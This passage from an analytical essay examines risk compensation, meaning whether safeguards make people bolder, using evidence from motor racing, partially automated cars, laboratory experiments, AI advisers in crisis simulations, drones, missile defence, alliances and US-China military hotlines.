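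The NASCAR drivers themselves were clearly safer on balance. Five years after the rule, ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* reported that accidents had become more common but nobody had died in competition in about 3,000 crashes.

It is less clear that the restraint caused the extra accidents. Tracks began replacing concrete walls with energy-absorbing ones in 2002, according to NASCAR's *A legacy of safety*, so a comparison of races before and after the rule may partly reflect the new walls. This matters little for the general theory, since softer walls are also a safeguard and drivers may have responded to both. A bigger problem is that USA Today (2002) counted 14% fewer accidents and spins in 2002 than in 2001. Most drivers wore the restraint for only part of 2001, so if they had responded to it quickly, the count should have risen.

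One possible explanation is that drivers were frightened at first, after NASCAR's biggest star, Dale Earnhardt, died in a crash in February 2001, and that the fear took a few years to fade. Econlib reports that Geoff Smith, the president of Roush Racing, later complained of "undeserved complacency" among drivers, though he said this after rivals had wrecked his team's cars three times in one season. According to Building Speed, only eight of the full-time drivers in 2015 had raced in 2001, and about four of those had been on the track when Earnhardt died.

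Accidents can also increase without anyone becoming bolder. After Bobby Allison's car nearly flew into a grandstand in 1987, NASCAR fitted the cars at its two fastest tracks with restrictor plates, which reduce engine power. The plates protected spectators, but drivers blamed them for mass pile-ups, including one in October 2001 that eliminated 16 of 43 cars. The plates gave the cars similar top speeds, and such cars tend to run in tight packs, where one mistake can wreck many of them. An accident count is therefore an imperfect measure of recklessness.

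### Formula One when crashes were deadlier

The Formula One result is much closer to Peltzman's. Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, estimated that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset of about 100%. But Formula One held far fewer races a year than NASCAR, so chance affects the estimate more, and the changes could have had a moderate benefit or done moderate harm.

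Potter also found a larger response when he looked only at how likely an accident was to kill the driver. Leonard Evans thought that people respond more to how likely an accident is than to how bad it would be, except when the danger feels close, as it may have in Formula One in the 1960s.

This could also explain why the offset was so much larger than in NASCAR. If drivers are careful mainly because they fear death, they have a lot of caution to give up when crashes become less deadly. Once death is unlikely, they still don't want to wreck the car and lose the race, and restraints and soft walls don't protect them from that. But the two studies covered different sports and measured different things, so this explanation is only a guess.

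### Why rewards for rank make people bolder

Suppose two equally good drivers compete for a prize worth 10. If both drive carefully or both drive boldly, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one is bold, that driver has an 80% chance. The expected harm from injury is 1 for a careful driver and 5 for a bold one. A new restraint then halves both, to 0.5 and 2.5. The table shows each driver's expected winnings minus the expected harm.

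| | Both careful | One bold, one careful | Both bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restraint | 4 each | Bold 3, careful 1 | 0 each |
| After the restraint | 4.5 each | Bold 5.5, careful 1.5 | 2.5 each |

Before the restraint, boldness raises a driver's expected winnings by 3 but adds 4 in expected injury, so both drivers stay careful. After the restraint, boldness adds only 2 in expected injury, so a driver does better by being bold whatever the other one does. Both become bold, their chances of winning go back to 50%, and each can expect 2.5, compared with 4 when there was no restraint. Both would do better if they both stayed careful, but a driver who stayed careful alone would do even worse.

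In Trammell's model of a single decision-maker, more safety can make disaster more likely, but the decision-maker is still better off by their own standards. When the decision-maker has a rival, a safeguard can leave everyone worse off, even if nobody overestimates how well it works.

The size of the prize matters too. If it were worth 6 instead of 10, boldness would add only 1.8 to a driver's expected winnings, less than the 2 it costs with the restraint. Both drivers would stay careful and keep the full benefit of the restraint.

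Real drivers seem to respond to what is at stake. Frick and Humphreys (2011), in *Prize Structure and Performance*, studied all 1,114 races in NASCAR's top series from 1975 to 2009. When prizes were one standard deviation more unequal, the winner's average speed was about 2.5 miles an hour higher, against an overall average of 118. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, found that larger prize gaps affected both drivers' results and their safety. In their NASCAR data, widening a small gap improved results considerably, but widening an above-average gap made no detectable difference. This suggests that competitors reach a limit beyond which a bigger prize does little to improve their results.

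People in a contest may also take risks that do not help them win. *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015) describes laboratory tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive one, fewer than 10% of people took no risk in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. People took less risk when there were fewer contestants, or when the experimenters stopped telling them what the winner had done in each round. Seeing risk-takers win may make taking risks look wiser than it is, because the risk-takers who lost attract less attention.

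None of these studies tested whether the same safeguard produces a larger offset when the rewards for winning are greater. The theory predicts that it does, and the racing results are consistent with that prediction, but nobody has observed the same drivers using a restraint both with and without a rival.

### An experiment with a technology race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, came closer by varying how dangerous it was to be bold while two people competed. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology, and 340 finished. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

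The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time would face a 30% risk after winning. Lowering the maximum is like adding a safeguard, because the same choices become less dangerous.

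The table compares what people did with the equilibrium of a simple model by Fernández Domingos and Han. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The risks are approximate and are based on the assumption that the winner chose Unsafe as often as the average player.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Risk of a setback | Unsafe choices in equilibrium | Risk in equilibrium |
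|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 6% | 100% | 10% |
| 60% | 56% | 33% | 100% | 60% |
| 90% | 56% | 51% | 0% | 0% |

In the model, the players behave like the two drivers. When the maximum danger is 90%, both start with Safe and then copy each other, so nobody suffers a setback. When it is 60%, both choose Unsafe throughout, so lowering the maximum raises the actual danger from zero to 60%. Over nine rounds, each player can then expect about 27 units, compared with 59 if both had stayed Safe. But a player who always chose Safe against an Unsafe rival would lose the race and earn only about 5.

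Real players responded much less. They chose Unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference before they collected the data. At 10% they chose it about 8 percentage points more often. These extra Unsafe choices offset only about 2% of the reduction in risk from lowering the maximum from 90% to 10%.

Even that small response is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in behaviour between the two groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not once they allowed for nationality, age, sex, attitude to risk and the pairing of players.

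The rival's choices seemed to matter more. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. Falling behind, which gave the paper its title, had a weaker effect. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe than players who were ahead, but the difference was barely significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to test either effect, and they warn that these associations don't prove cause. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk people would have taken without one.

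### Umpires, repetition and limited losses

Rival states can face the same pressure as these competitors. If a safeguard makes one government bolder, the other may lose ground by staying cautious. Racing officials can interrupt this process, but nobody has the authority to do the same to two nuclear powers. After an accident, the officials usually wave a yellow flag, and every car has to slow down and stop overtaking until the track is clear. Only 11 of the 1,114 races that Frick and Humphreys studied had no such interruption.

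Officials also decide how much risk to allow. ABC News' *The New NASCAR* reports that NASCAR relaxed its rules on driving after making the cars safer. According to ISHN, Formula One slowed its cars after Ayrton Senna died in 1994, then planned faster ones for 2017. Organisers have a commercial reason to permit some danger, since *The demand for aggressive behavior in american stock car racing* (2011) links aggressive driving to larger television audiences. Some apparent risk compensation by drivers may therefore come from officials allowing more risk once the cars are safer.

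NASCAR drivers also meet the same rivals in dozens of races a year and walk away from most crashes, so they can learn how much protection they have. Leaders face few serious confrontations and may never find out whether a safeguard worked or they were lucky.

A crash usually puts a driver out of one race, and a setback in the experiment cost the winner a few pounds and the loser nothing. A nuclear war could destroy both sides, so a leader has far more reason to be careful than any of these competitors had. But the leader also knows that the rival has the same reason to back down, and may press harder because of it.

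## Do people take more risk when a machine shares control?

A driver with a seat belt or anti-lock brakes still does all the driving, but many newer cars take over part of it. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver chooses and slows down to keep a set distance from the car ahead. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Cars with both have partial automation, and their drivers must keep watching the road because the systems can't handle many ordinary situations. Partial automation is a closer comparison than a seat belt for a president with an AI adviser, because the person and the machine each do part of the job.

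Drivers who share control with a machine might choose to take more risk, for example by setting a higher speed, or they might pay less attention. Setting a higher speed because the car seems safer is clearly risk compensation. Inattention is harder to classify, because a driver who picks up a phone because the car is steering has chosen to take a risk, but one who gets bored and stops concentrating may not have.

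### Speed

For *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (2022), Monfort, Reagan and colleagues lent 40 drivers around Boston a Volvo or a Range Rover for about four weeks. In free-flowing traffic, the chance that they were speeding was 77% when they drove manually, 95% with adaptive cruise control and 96% with lane centring as well. Speeding drivers also went slightly faster with either system, at about 7 miles an hour over the limit compared with 6.1 in manual driving.

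According to IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021), an increase of about 1 mile an hour raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. That figure comes from a standard formula, not from real crashes, and it leaves out any benefit from adaptive cruise control, such as longer following distances. The extra speed would offset 40% of the benefit if the system would otherwise cut the risk of a fatal crash by 20%, and all of it if the cut would be 9%.

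These drivers may not have felt any safer, however. A driver aiming for 58 in a 55 zone drifts up and down when driving manually and is sometimes under the limit. Cruise control holds the car at 58, so the same driver speeds all the time at the same average speed. A simulator study, *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025), fits this explanation, because whether the system improved compliance with the limit depended on the margin of error the researchers allowed. But steadier driving removes the upward drifts, so on its own it should have made speeding drivers exceed the limit by less, and in Boston they exceeded it by more. The controls may explain part of that, since both cars let drivers change the set speed in steps of 5 miles an hour.

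People also choose when to switch the system on. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* found that drivers used partial automation less when driving was more demanding. They therefore used it more in easier conditions, when they might have driven faster anyway. Monfort and colleagues reduced this problem by looking only at free-flowing traffic.

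Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman followed 24 people for a month each in a Tesla or a Cadillac (*The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior*, 2025). On motorways, stretches of speeding lasted almost three times as long with partial automation as without it, and drivers went somewhat further over the limit. Automation would also lengthen these stretches just by holding a steady speed, so the extra speed is better evidence of compensation than the extra time.

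Some drivers seem to respond much more than others. The Israeli study *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* linked three safety systems to more speeding tickets in a full year of national records. Once the researchers accounted for drivers' other traffic offences, the link appeared only among those who tended to commit them. This fits Hedlund's condition that people need a reason to change their behaviour, since a driver who never wanted to speed gains nothing from being able to speed more safely.

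### Attention

The evidence that drivers pay less attention is stronger. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) describes a small study of ten Volvo drivers, who were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with partial automation as at the start. They were also 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) analysed four sets of recordings of everyday driving. Drivers did things other than driving more often, and for more of the time, when partial automation was on than when it was available but off.

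Some of this is deliberate. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people who had never used partial automation and drove a Tesla for a month. The car reminded them to steer if it detected no hands on the wheel, and the warnings became more insistent if they did not respond. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of more insistent warnings fell by 64%. About half of the reminders came when the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough, so a reminder doesn't prove that the driver was distracted. But the drivers also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away or doing something else, because they had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car responded.

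Inattention can do more damage than a little extra speed, because the driver is the machine's backup. Suppose that an attentive driver without automation misses 2 of every 1,000 hazards. The machine misses 10, but an attentive driver catches 9 of those, so only 1 gets past both. A distracted driver catches only 7, so 3 get past. Automation that should have halved the danger has instead raised it by half, an offset of 200%.

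A month of uneventful driving can also lead people to overtrust a machine, whether or not they want to take more risk. If the machine fails once in 50,000 miles, nearly everyone who tries it for 1,000 miles will see no failures, so their trust may grow well beyond what the evidence supports. In every investigation of a fatal crash with partial automation that IIHS had seen by 2020, investigators named driver disengagement as a major factor, though disengagement can come from boredom as well as from overtrust.

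The design of the system may affect how much risk drivers take. Some systems switch off when the driver steers, while others stay on and let the driver adjust the car's path. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40 to 48% less likely to say they would stay hands-off when the road ahead looked tricky. Drivers of the other cars may be reluctant to steer because they would then have to switch the system on again. However, the survey measured only stated intentions, and more careful people may have bought the cars that allow shared steering.

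Speeding and inattention often go together. IIHS's *Drivers use their cellphones more when speeding, telematics data show* (2026) found that in free-flowing traffic, people handled their phones more the further they exceeded the limit. This makes it harder to blame a crash on one or the other.

### Crashes

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, used police records from 17 American states to test whether partial automation prevents crashes. In an initial comparison of Nissan Rogues, the rate of front-to-rear crashes was 49% lower in cars with automatic emergency braking, and 62% lower in cars with partial automation, than in cars with no crash-avoidance technology (IIHS, 2024).

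However, the apparent benefit was the same on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch on partial automation. The difference was also largest in the dark, and the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights. Among BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect on crashes in which a car drifts out of its lane. She concluded that no convincing evidence showed partial automation was preventing crashes.

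This could mean that drivers offset the whole benefit, or that the benefit was very small to begin with. Emergency braking already prevents up to half of rear-end crashes, and partial automation relies on similar sensors, so it may fail in the same situations. The records show only which cars had partial automation, not whether it was on. Without a good estimate of how many crashes it should have prevented, nobody can work out how much of the benefit drivers offset.

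Emergency braking has worked well, probably in part because it intervenes only when a crash is close. Like electronic stability control, it gives drivers little to notice on an ordinary trip. Removing the driver seems to work even better. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had a 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas. Passengers in the driverless cars can't set a higher speed, and nobody has to stay alert in case the machine fails.

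### Three experiments with balloons

*The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) studied automation in a much simpler setting. Students played a version of the balloon game from the helmet experiment, this time for small amounts of real money.

In the first experiment, 55 students inflated some balloons by pressing a key for each pump and others by starting a computer that kept pumping until they told it to stop. On balloons that did not burst, they averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer, so automation seemed to make them more cautious. But the computer did not make balloons less likely to burst, so the experiment did not test a safeguard. The computer also kept pumping while a player hesitated, which did not happen by hand, so players may have stopped it early to avoid overshooting.

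The second experiment avoided this problem because the computer did all the pumping after the start. Chen and Zhang varied only how much control the 43 students had over starting it. The table shows the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst, and how in control the students felt on a seven-point scale.

| How the pumping started | Pumps | Feeling of control |
|---|---|---|
| By itself | 20.5 | 3.8 |
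| The student pressed a key when prompted, or the computer started | 21.2 | 4.1 |
| The student chose when to press a key that the computer specified | 21.7 | 4.6 |

Chen and Zhang concluded that more automation weakens people's sense of control, and that this makes them take less risk. The effect on risk-taking was small, about 6% between the first row and the last. In a fourth condition, students chose both the key and the moment. Their feeling of control rose to 5.1, but their pumping did not differ significantly from that in any other condition. Students also rated their control after each balloon was finished, so pumping a long way without a burst may have made them feel in control, rather than the feeling leading them to pump more.

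The third experiment is the closest to risk compensation. A warning flashed when a balloon was roughly halfway to bursting, but it appeared for only 20%, 50% or 80% of balloons. Before each balloon, the screen showed the 51 students which rate applied. They averaged 32.5 pumps at 20% reliability, 34.6 at 50% and 37.4 at 80%.

Reliable warnings increased risk-taking, while automation reduced it. Chen and Zhang explain this by saying that people take more risk when they feel more in control. A reliable warning gives players a greater sense of control because they can better predict the result of their actions. Players feel less in control when a computer starts the pumping, because they do less of the task themselves.

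A simpler explanation for the third result is that reliable warnings gave people a good reason to pump more, however much in control they felt. The warning came between 45% and 55% of the way to the bursting point, so if it flashed at pump 30, the balloon could not burst before pump 55. A player who had planned to stop at 32 could safely continue to 54. Chen and Zhang's analysis supports this explanation, since the feeling of control accounted for only about a fifth of the effect of reliability.

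The findings therefore don't really conflict, because the second experiment changed who acted without making anything safer, while the third gave people real protection. In the third, the number of bursts did not change significantly. If it really did stay the same, the players used the warnings to earn more money rather than to burst fewer balloons, which is full compensation. The players knew how often the warnings would appear, so they were not overtrusting them.

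### AI in a simulated crisis

Christopher Whyte's crisis simulations come closer to the decisions leaders make. The professionals in them hesitated when AI was in charge, but not when it was only an aid. As in Chen and Zhang's first two experiments, people seemed less bold when the machine took over more of the task.

According to the VCU Wilder School, Whyte attributes this to uncertainty about what the system can do, who is in command and who is morally responsible. He does not think exposure to the technology would be enough to remove that uncertainty. The drivers in Boston did change within a month, but their system worked every day and they remained responsible for the car.

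The result for AI as an aid matters most here, because leaders mostly use AI this way. It could mean that such an aid does not make people bolder, or that people did not believe the aid made the crisis safer and so had nothing to compensate for. A slow response to a real warning can also be dangerous, so hesitation is not the same as caution. Kahn and colleagues found that 236 West Point cadets had better-calibrated trust in an algorithm's advice than the general public, but their study measured trust in advice, not willingness to take risks.

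### How to tell compensation from overtrust

A better experiment would separate how safe the AI makes a confrontation from how safe people think it is. Suppose players face ten simulated confrontations and can enter or avoid each one. Entering can win them something, but without AI it carries a 5% chance of disaster. The AI cuts that to 3%. Researchers would randomly assign players to four groups:

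1. The first group has no AI.
2. The second has the AI working in the background, and does not know about it.
3. The third knows about the AI and knows that the danger is now 3%.
4. The fourth knows about the AI but has to judge for itself how well it works.

The table shows invented results in which the fourth group comes to believe the danger is only 2%. The expected number of disasters is the number of confrontations entered times the true danger of each.

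| Group | Confrontations entered | True danger of each | Expected disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Hidden AI | 5 | 3% | 0.15 |
| AI, danger known | 7 | 3% | 0.21 |
| AI, danger misjudged | 8 | 3% | 0.24 |

When the AI is hidden, players don't change their behaviour, and there are 0.10 fewer disasters. Players who know the true danger enter two more confrontations, which adds back 0.06 disasters, so compensation offsets 60% of the benefit. Those who overestimate the AI enter one more than that, which adds another 0.03, so overtrust offsets a further 30%. The researchers set the true danger themselves, so they could calculate the expected disasters from players' choices instead of waiting for enough disasters to count.

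They would also need to ask the fourth group how dangerous each confrontation seemed before every choice. Otherwise, they might mistake players who were merely excited by a new tool for players who overestimated it. Players in every group would have to make the final decision themselves, because Whyte's results suggest that giving the AI authority changes behaviour for other reasons. The game should last long enough for people to get used to the system, as the drivers did over a month.

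Chen and Zhang's third experiment already has something like the third group, since its players knew how reliable the warnings were. It could test for overtrust if some players had to learn the reliability for themselves. Researchers could measure attention separately by letting players open the original reports behind the AI's advice and recording how often they did. A player who stopped checking but didn't enter confrontations more often would be like a driver who looks at a phone without speeding up.

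## Have states grown bolder behind earlier safeguards?

Governments had safeguards against war or its harms long before they had AI. Drones keep pilots out of danger, missile defences limit the damage from an attack, and allies share the burden of a war. These resemble injury protection because they reduce the harm when something goes wrong. Hotlines and agreed rules for military encounters are a form of crash avoidance, and are the closest precedent for an AI system that leaders trust to contain a confrontation. Officials in Beijing seem to think that these hotlines and rules make the United States bolder.

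### Drones

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) uses these incidents to introduce the idea that drones can keep a crisis from growing. The incidents are only suggestive, since Russia may have reacted more strongly to the loss of the jet partly because it was the second shootdown.

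Drones may also make leaders more willing to start a confrontation. Earlier studies that Lin-Greenberg cites found that US presidents, security officials and the American public were all more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg calls this a moral hazard effect. In the terms used for drivers, it is closer to risk compensation, because the drone removes the danger to the pilot instead of shifting it to someone else. But preferring drones does not necessarily make a leader bolder, since a president who would have sent a crewed plane anyway takes less risk by sending a drone.

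To study what happens after a loss, Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the US response to a crisis between two invented countries, Katunia and its neighbour Dakastan, which was a US ally. A Katunian missile had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

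None of the four drone teams proposed a military strike, but all three teams that had lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance that the three teams proposing strikes would be exactly those three is 1 in 35. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. Some of their members joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Two of the teams that had lost a crew also decided to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, though they knew this could escalate the crisis.

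In the wargame, the loss of the crewed plane always involved four deaths, so the results can't show whether officers were reacting to the deaths or to the attack on a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg's survey of 158 US military officers helps separate the two by varying whether the aircraft had a pilot and whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers chose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

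The strongest objection is that these experiments stop after one response. The games had no opposing team, so Katunia could not react and nobody could see whether restraint ended the crisis or invited another attack. Several members of the drone teams worried that it would invite one. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect no retaliation. A government might also lose patience after repeated losses. And the players were military planners, who advise on such decisions but don't usually make them.

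In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make conflict between states more frequent but less intense. The table uses invented numbers for a year of reconnaissance flights near a rival's border to show how both can happen.

| | Flights | Chance that the rival shoots down each one | Chance that a loss leads to strikes | Expected rounds of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 10 | 2% | 50% | 0.10 |
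| Drones, same number of flights | 10 | 2% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Drones, more flights | 30 | 2% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Drones, more flights and a bolder rival | 30 | 4% | 10% | 0.12 |

Switching to drones should cut the expected rounds of strikes from 0.10 to 0.02. If the government triples its flights, it loses half of that benefit, but the border is still safer than with crewed aircraft. The offset passes 100% only when the rival also becomes twice as likely to shoot. Researchers who counted incidents would find three times as many in the third row as in the first, and could wrongly conclude that drones had made war more likely.

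MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports Lin-Greenberg's view that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". Governments can clash at these lower levels without escalating further. A leader may send a drone simply because no pilot is at risk, even without believing that the crisis can be controlled. We can therefore learn little from the evidence on drones about what leaders would do if they trusted a system to prevent escalation.

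### Missile defence

Missile defence was partly meant to let the United States act more boldly. In 2001, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that without a national missile defence, hostile states with a few missiles could use "nuclear blackmail" to stop the United States from sending forces against them. A defence would restore that freedom to act. President George W. Bush ordered its deployment in December 2002. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, analysed the risks this freedom might bring.

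Powell's model is about brinkmanship, in which each state presses the other by raising a shared risk of war until one of them backs down or events get out of control. A state's resolve is the largest risk of a nuclear attack that it would accept in order to prevail. Call the value of prevailing w, the cost of backing down s and the cost of a nuclear attack d. A defence with effectiveness e, between 0 and 1, cuts the expected cost of an attack to (1 − e)d. If the risk of attack is r, pressing on is worth w(1 − r) − (1 − e)dr on average, and backing down is worth −s. The state is indifferent between them when r equals its resolve:

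resolve = (w + s) / (w + (1 − e)d)

Suppose the state values prevailing at 10, backing down at 0 and an attack at −90. The table shows how the state's resolve changes as its defence improves, and the chance that an attack would get through if the state ran the largest risk it would accept.

| Effectiveness of the defence | Largest risk of attack accepted | Chance that an attack gets through |
|---|---|---|
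| None | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% | 9% |
| 80% | 36% | 7% |
| 90% | 53% | 5% |

With a 90% defence, the state will accept five times the risk of attack. Its chance of being hit falls from 10% to about 5%, whereas it would have fallen to 1% if the state had stayed as cautious as before. The extra risk-taking therefore offsets a little under half of the defence's benefit. So far this is ordinary partial compensation, because the state is still safer than it was without the defence.

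The rival can make the result much worse. States in Powell's model seldom run the largest risk they would accept, because a crisis develops only when each side thinks it might outlast the other. When both know which of them is more resolute, the less resolute one gives way at the start. Suppose the United States faces a small nuclear state that cares far more about the dispute. Without a defence, the United States usually stays out, and there is little danger. A fairly good defence makes it more willing to intervene, but then neither side can be sure who would give way first, and they are more likely to push each other into a disaster that neither wanted.

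Powell found that against such an opponent, the chance of a nuclear weapon striking the United States rises as the defence improves, and falls only once the defence is extremely good. The chance that the opponent launches an attack doesn't drop below its original level until the defence is almost flawless. For comparison, the reported design goal for the American system was to be 95% effective against a small attack. William Perry, a former defence secretary, thought it might reach 80 to 90% on the test range within a few years and do much worse in real use.

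This is an offset of more than 100%, and it doesn't depend on overtrust. Powell stresses that the United States in the model knows exactly how well its defence works. It accepts greater danger because it wins more disputes, and it is better off by its own standards, much like the decision-maker in Trammell's model.

However, Powell deduced all this from a model and did not observe how any government behaved behind a missile defence. The worst results assume a very determined opponent, and Powell describes the numbers as only suggestive. In the model, a moderately good defence barely changes how often the United States intervenes. The model's states can really choose only how long to hold on. They can't slow a crisis down or make it less dangerous while they bargain, which leaders often try to do and an AI adviser might help them do.

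### Alliances

An alliance reduces the protected state's losses from a war by shifting some of them to its ally, so any boldness that results is moral hazard. Suppose a government could gain 3 units from threatening its neighbour, with a 4% chance of a war in which it would lose 100. The expected loss is 4, so it holds back. If an ally would bear 40 of the 100, the government's expected loss falls to 2.4, and the threat becomes worthwhile even though the war is no less likely or destructive.

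Political scientists disagree about how much this matters. Brett Benson has reported evidence that protection can make allies more aggressive, as have Neil Narang and Rupal Mehta. Michael Beckley has argued that allies have rarely dragged the United States into wars it would otherwise have avoided.

These findings can both be right, because the first is about the protected state's behaviour and the second is about its protector's. An ally might threaten its neighbours more often while the United States refuses to follow it into a fight. There would then be few entanglements but more confrontations, some of which could escalate without American involvement. A treaty can also limit the problem by promising help only if someone else attacks first.

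Comparisons between states with and without allies have the same weakness as the early seat belt figures, since governments may seek allies because they already expect conflict. A protected state could then have more disputes than an unprotected one even if the alliance caused none of them. Even a result without this weakness would be a poor guide to AI, since an AI system, unlike an ally, suffers no losses in a war it fails to prevent.

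### The Chinese argument against guardrails

Hotlines are a much closer parallel. The United States and the Soviet Union built up direct military contacts after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent collisions at sea. American officials later sought similar arrangements with China. The two countries agreed to a presidential hotline in the late 1990s and a defence hotline in 2008. In 2014 they added rules for ships and aircraft to keep a safe distance and avoid reckless manoeuvres. US officials often call such measures guardrails.

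China has been reluctant to hold military talks with the United States. It suspended several sets of talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In June 2023 its defence minister refused to meet his American counterpart, officially because the United States had imposed sanctions on him. Yun Sun, who directs the China programme at the Stimson Center, an American research institute, gives a deeper reason in *Why China Won't Talk With America's Military* (2023), published in Foreign Affairs. She writes that Beijing sees military dialogue as a safety net that lets the United States keep operating in the western Pacific without fear of the consequences. Without it, American officers can't be sure where China's limits are, and Beijing hopes this will make them more careful.

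Here one government applies the theory of risk compensation to another, hoping that removing a safeguard will make the other side cautious again. Beijing has an extra reason to make this argument, because it wants US forces to leave.

Other sources also describe Chinese concern that safeguards could make the United States bolder. International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) draws on interviews with Chinese experts, most of whom had worked for government or military think-tanks. One was concerned that very clear rules for avoiding clashes could make American crews less restrained. Another said, "Don't come, and then it will be safe". In Foreign Affairs' *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (2025), former US deputy secretary of state Kurt Campbell writes that Beijing sees a code of conduct as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". On this view, the United States could keep sailing through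 disputed waters because it would know how to get out of any trouble that followed.

Some objections in these accounts have nothing to do with American boldness. Chinese experts told Crisis Group that the rules mainly protect US forces near China, since Chinese forces seldom operate near the United States. That would be true even if the rules didn't change how anyone behaved. Qin Gang, China's foreign minister in 2023, objected that guardrails would stop China from responding when others slandered or attacked it. Campbell adds that Beijing fears a written agreement would lock in its weaker military position, and that the Communist Party doesn't want officers making decisions in a crisis. China's refusal to talk is therefore not good evidence that its leaders are worried about risk compensation in particular.

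It is also hard to know how widely Chinese leaders share the view. In *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow comment on four translated articles by Chinese scholars. Two of the articles recommend more hotlines and rules, much as American officials do. Wuthnow doubts that the articles reflect what senior officers think, because civilians wrote them. Hsiao points to other passages that treat escalation as a normal part of managing a crisis. Two of the scholars count the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis as a success for China, which fired missiles into the sea about 56 kilometres from Taiwan's main commercial ports. One describes the aim as "fighting without breaking".

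### Does withholding them make Washington careful?

The suspension of talks offers a rough test, because US forces should have kept further away afterwards if Beijing is right. They were still operating in the Taiwan Strait and over the South China Sea in 2023. That June, a Chinese warship crossed the bow of an American destroyer in the strait at about 140 metres, and in October a Chinese fighter flew within about 3 metres of an American B-52 bomber over the South China Sea. But two incidents can't show whether the United States would have sent more ships and aircraft, or sent them closer, if the talks had continued.

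The hotlines may never have made anyone feel very safe. Pacific Forum's *Another “hotline” with China isn’t the answer* recounts that after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in 2001, Chinese officials did not answer US calls for 24 hours. They did not pick up in February 2023 either, when the United States found a Chinese balloon in its airspace. People compensate for protection they believe they have, so an American commander who expects nobody to answer has little reason to take more risks because a hotline exists. This is the main weakness of the US–China case as a test of risk compensation.

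The channels seem to have helped when they have worked. In the autumn of 2020, Beijing misread American moves as signs of a possible attack on its outposts in the South China Sea, and US officials used the defence channels to explain that no attack was coming. Sun reports that China frequently sought talks on crisis management in the last six months of Donald Trump's first term, because it feared he would start a war over Taiwan to win re-election. Beijing apparently wants such safeguards more when it thinks war is likely than when it expects the Americans to be careful anyway.

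If a reliable hotline halved the chance that an incident would turn into a war, then by the offset formula American forces would have to cause twice as many incidents to cancel the benefit, and Beijing's argument would fail on safety grounds if the increase were any smaller. An increase that large seems unlikely, because the United States has a limited number of ships and aircraft for patrols and already has strong reasons to patrol. Beijing might still reject the hotline over a much smaller increase, since it objects to the patrols themselves as well as to the danger of war.

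### The American and Australian replies

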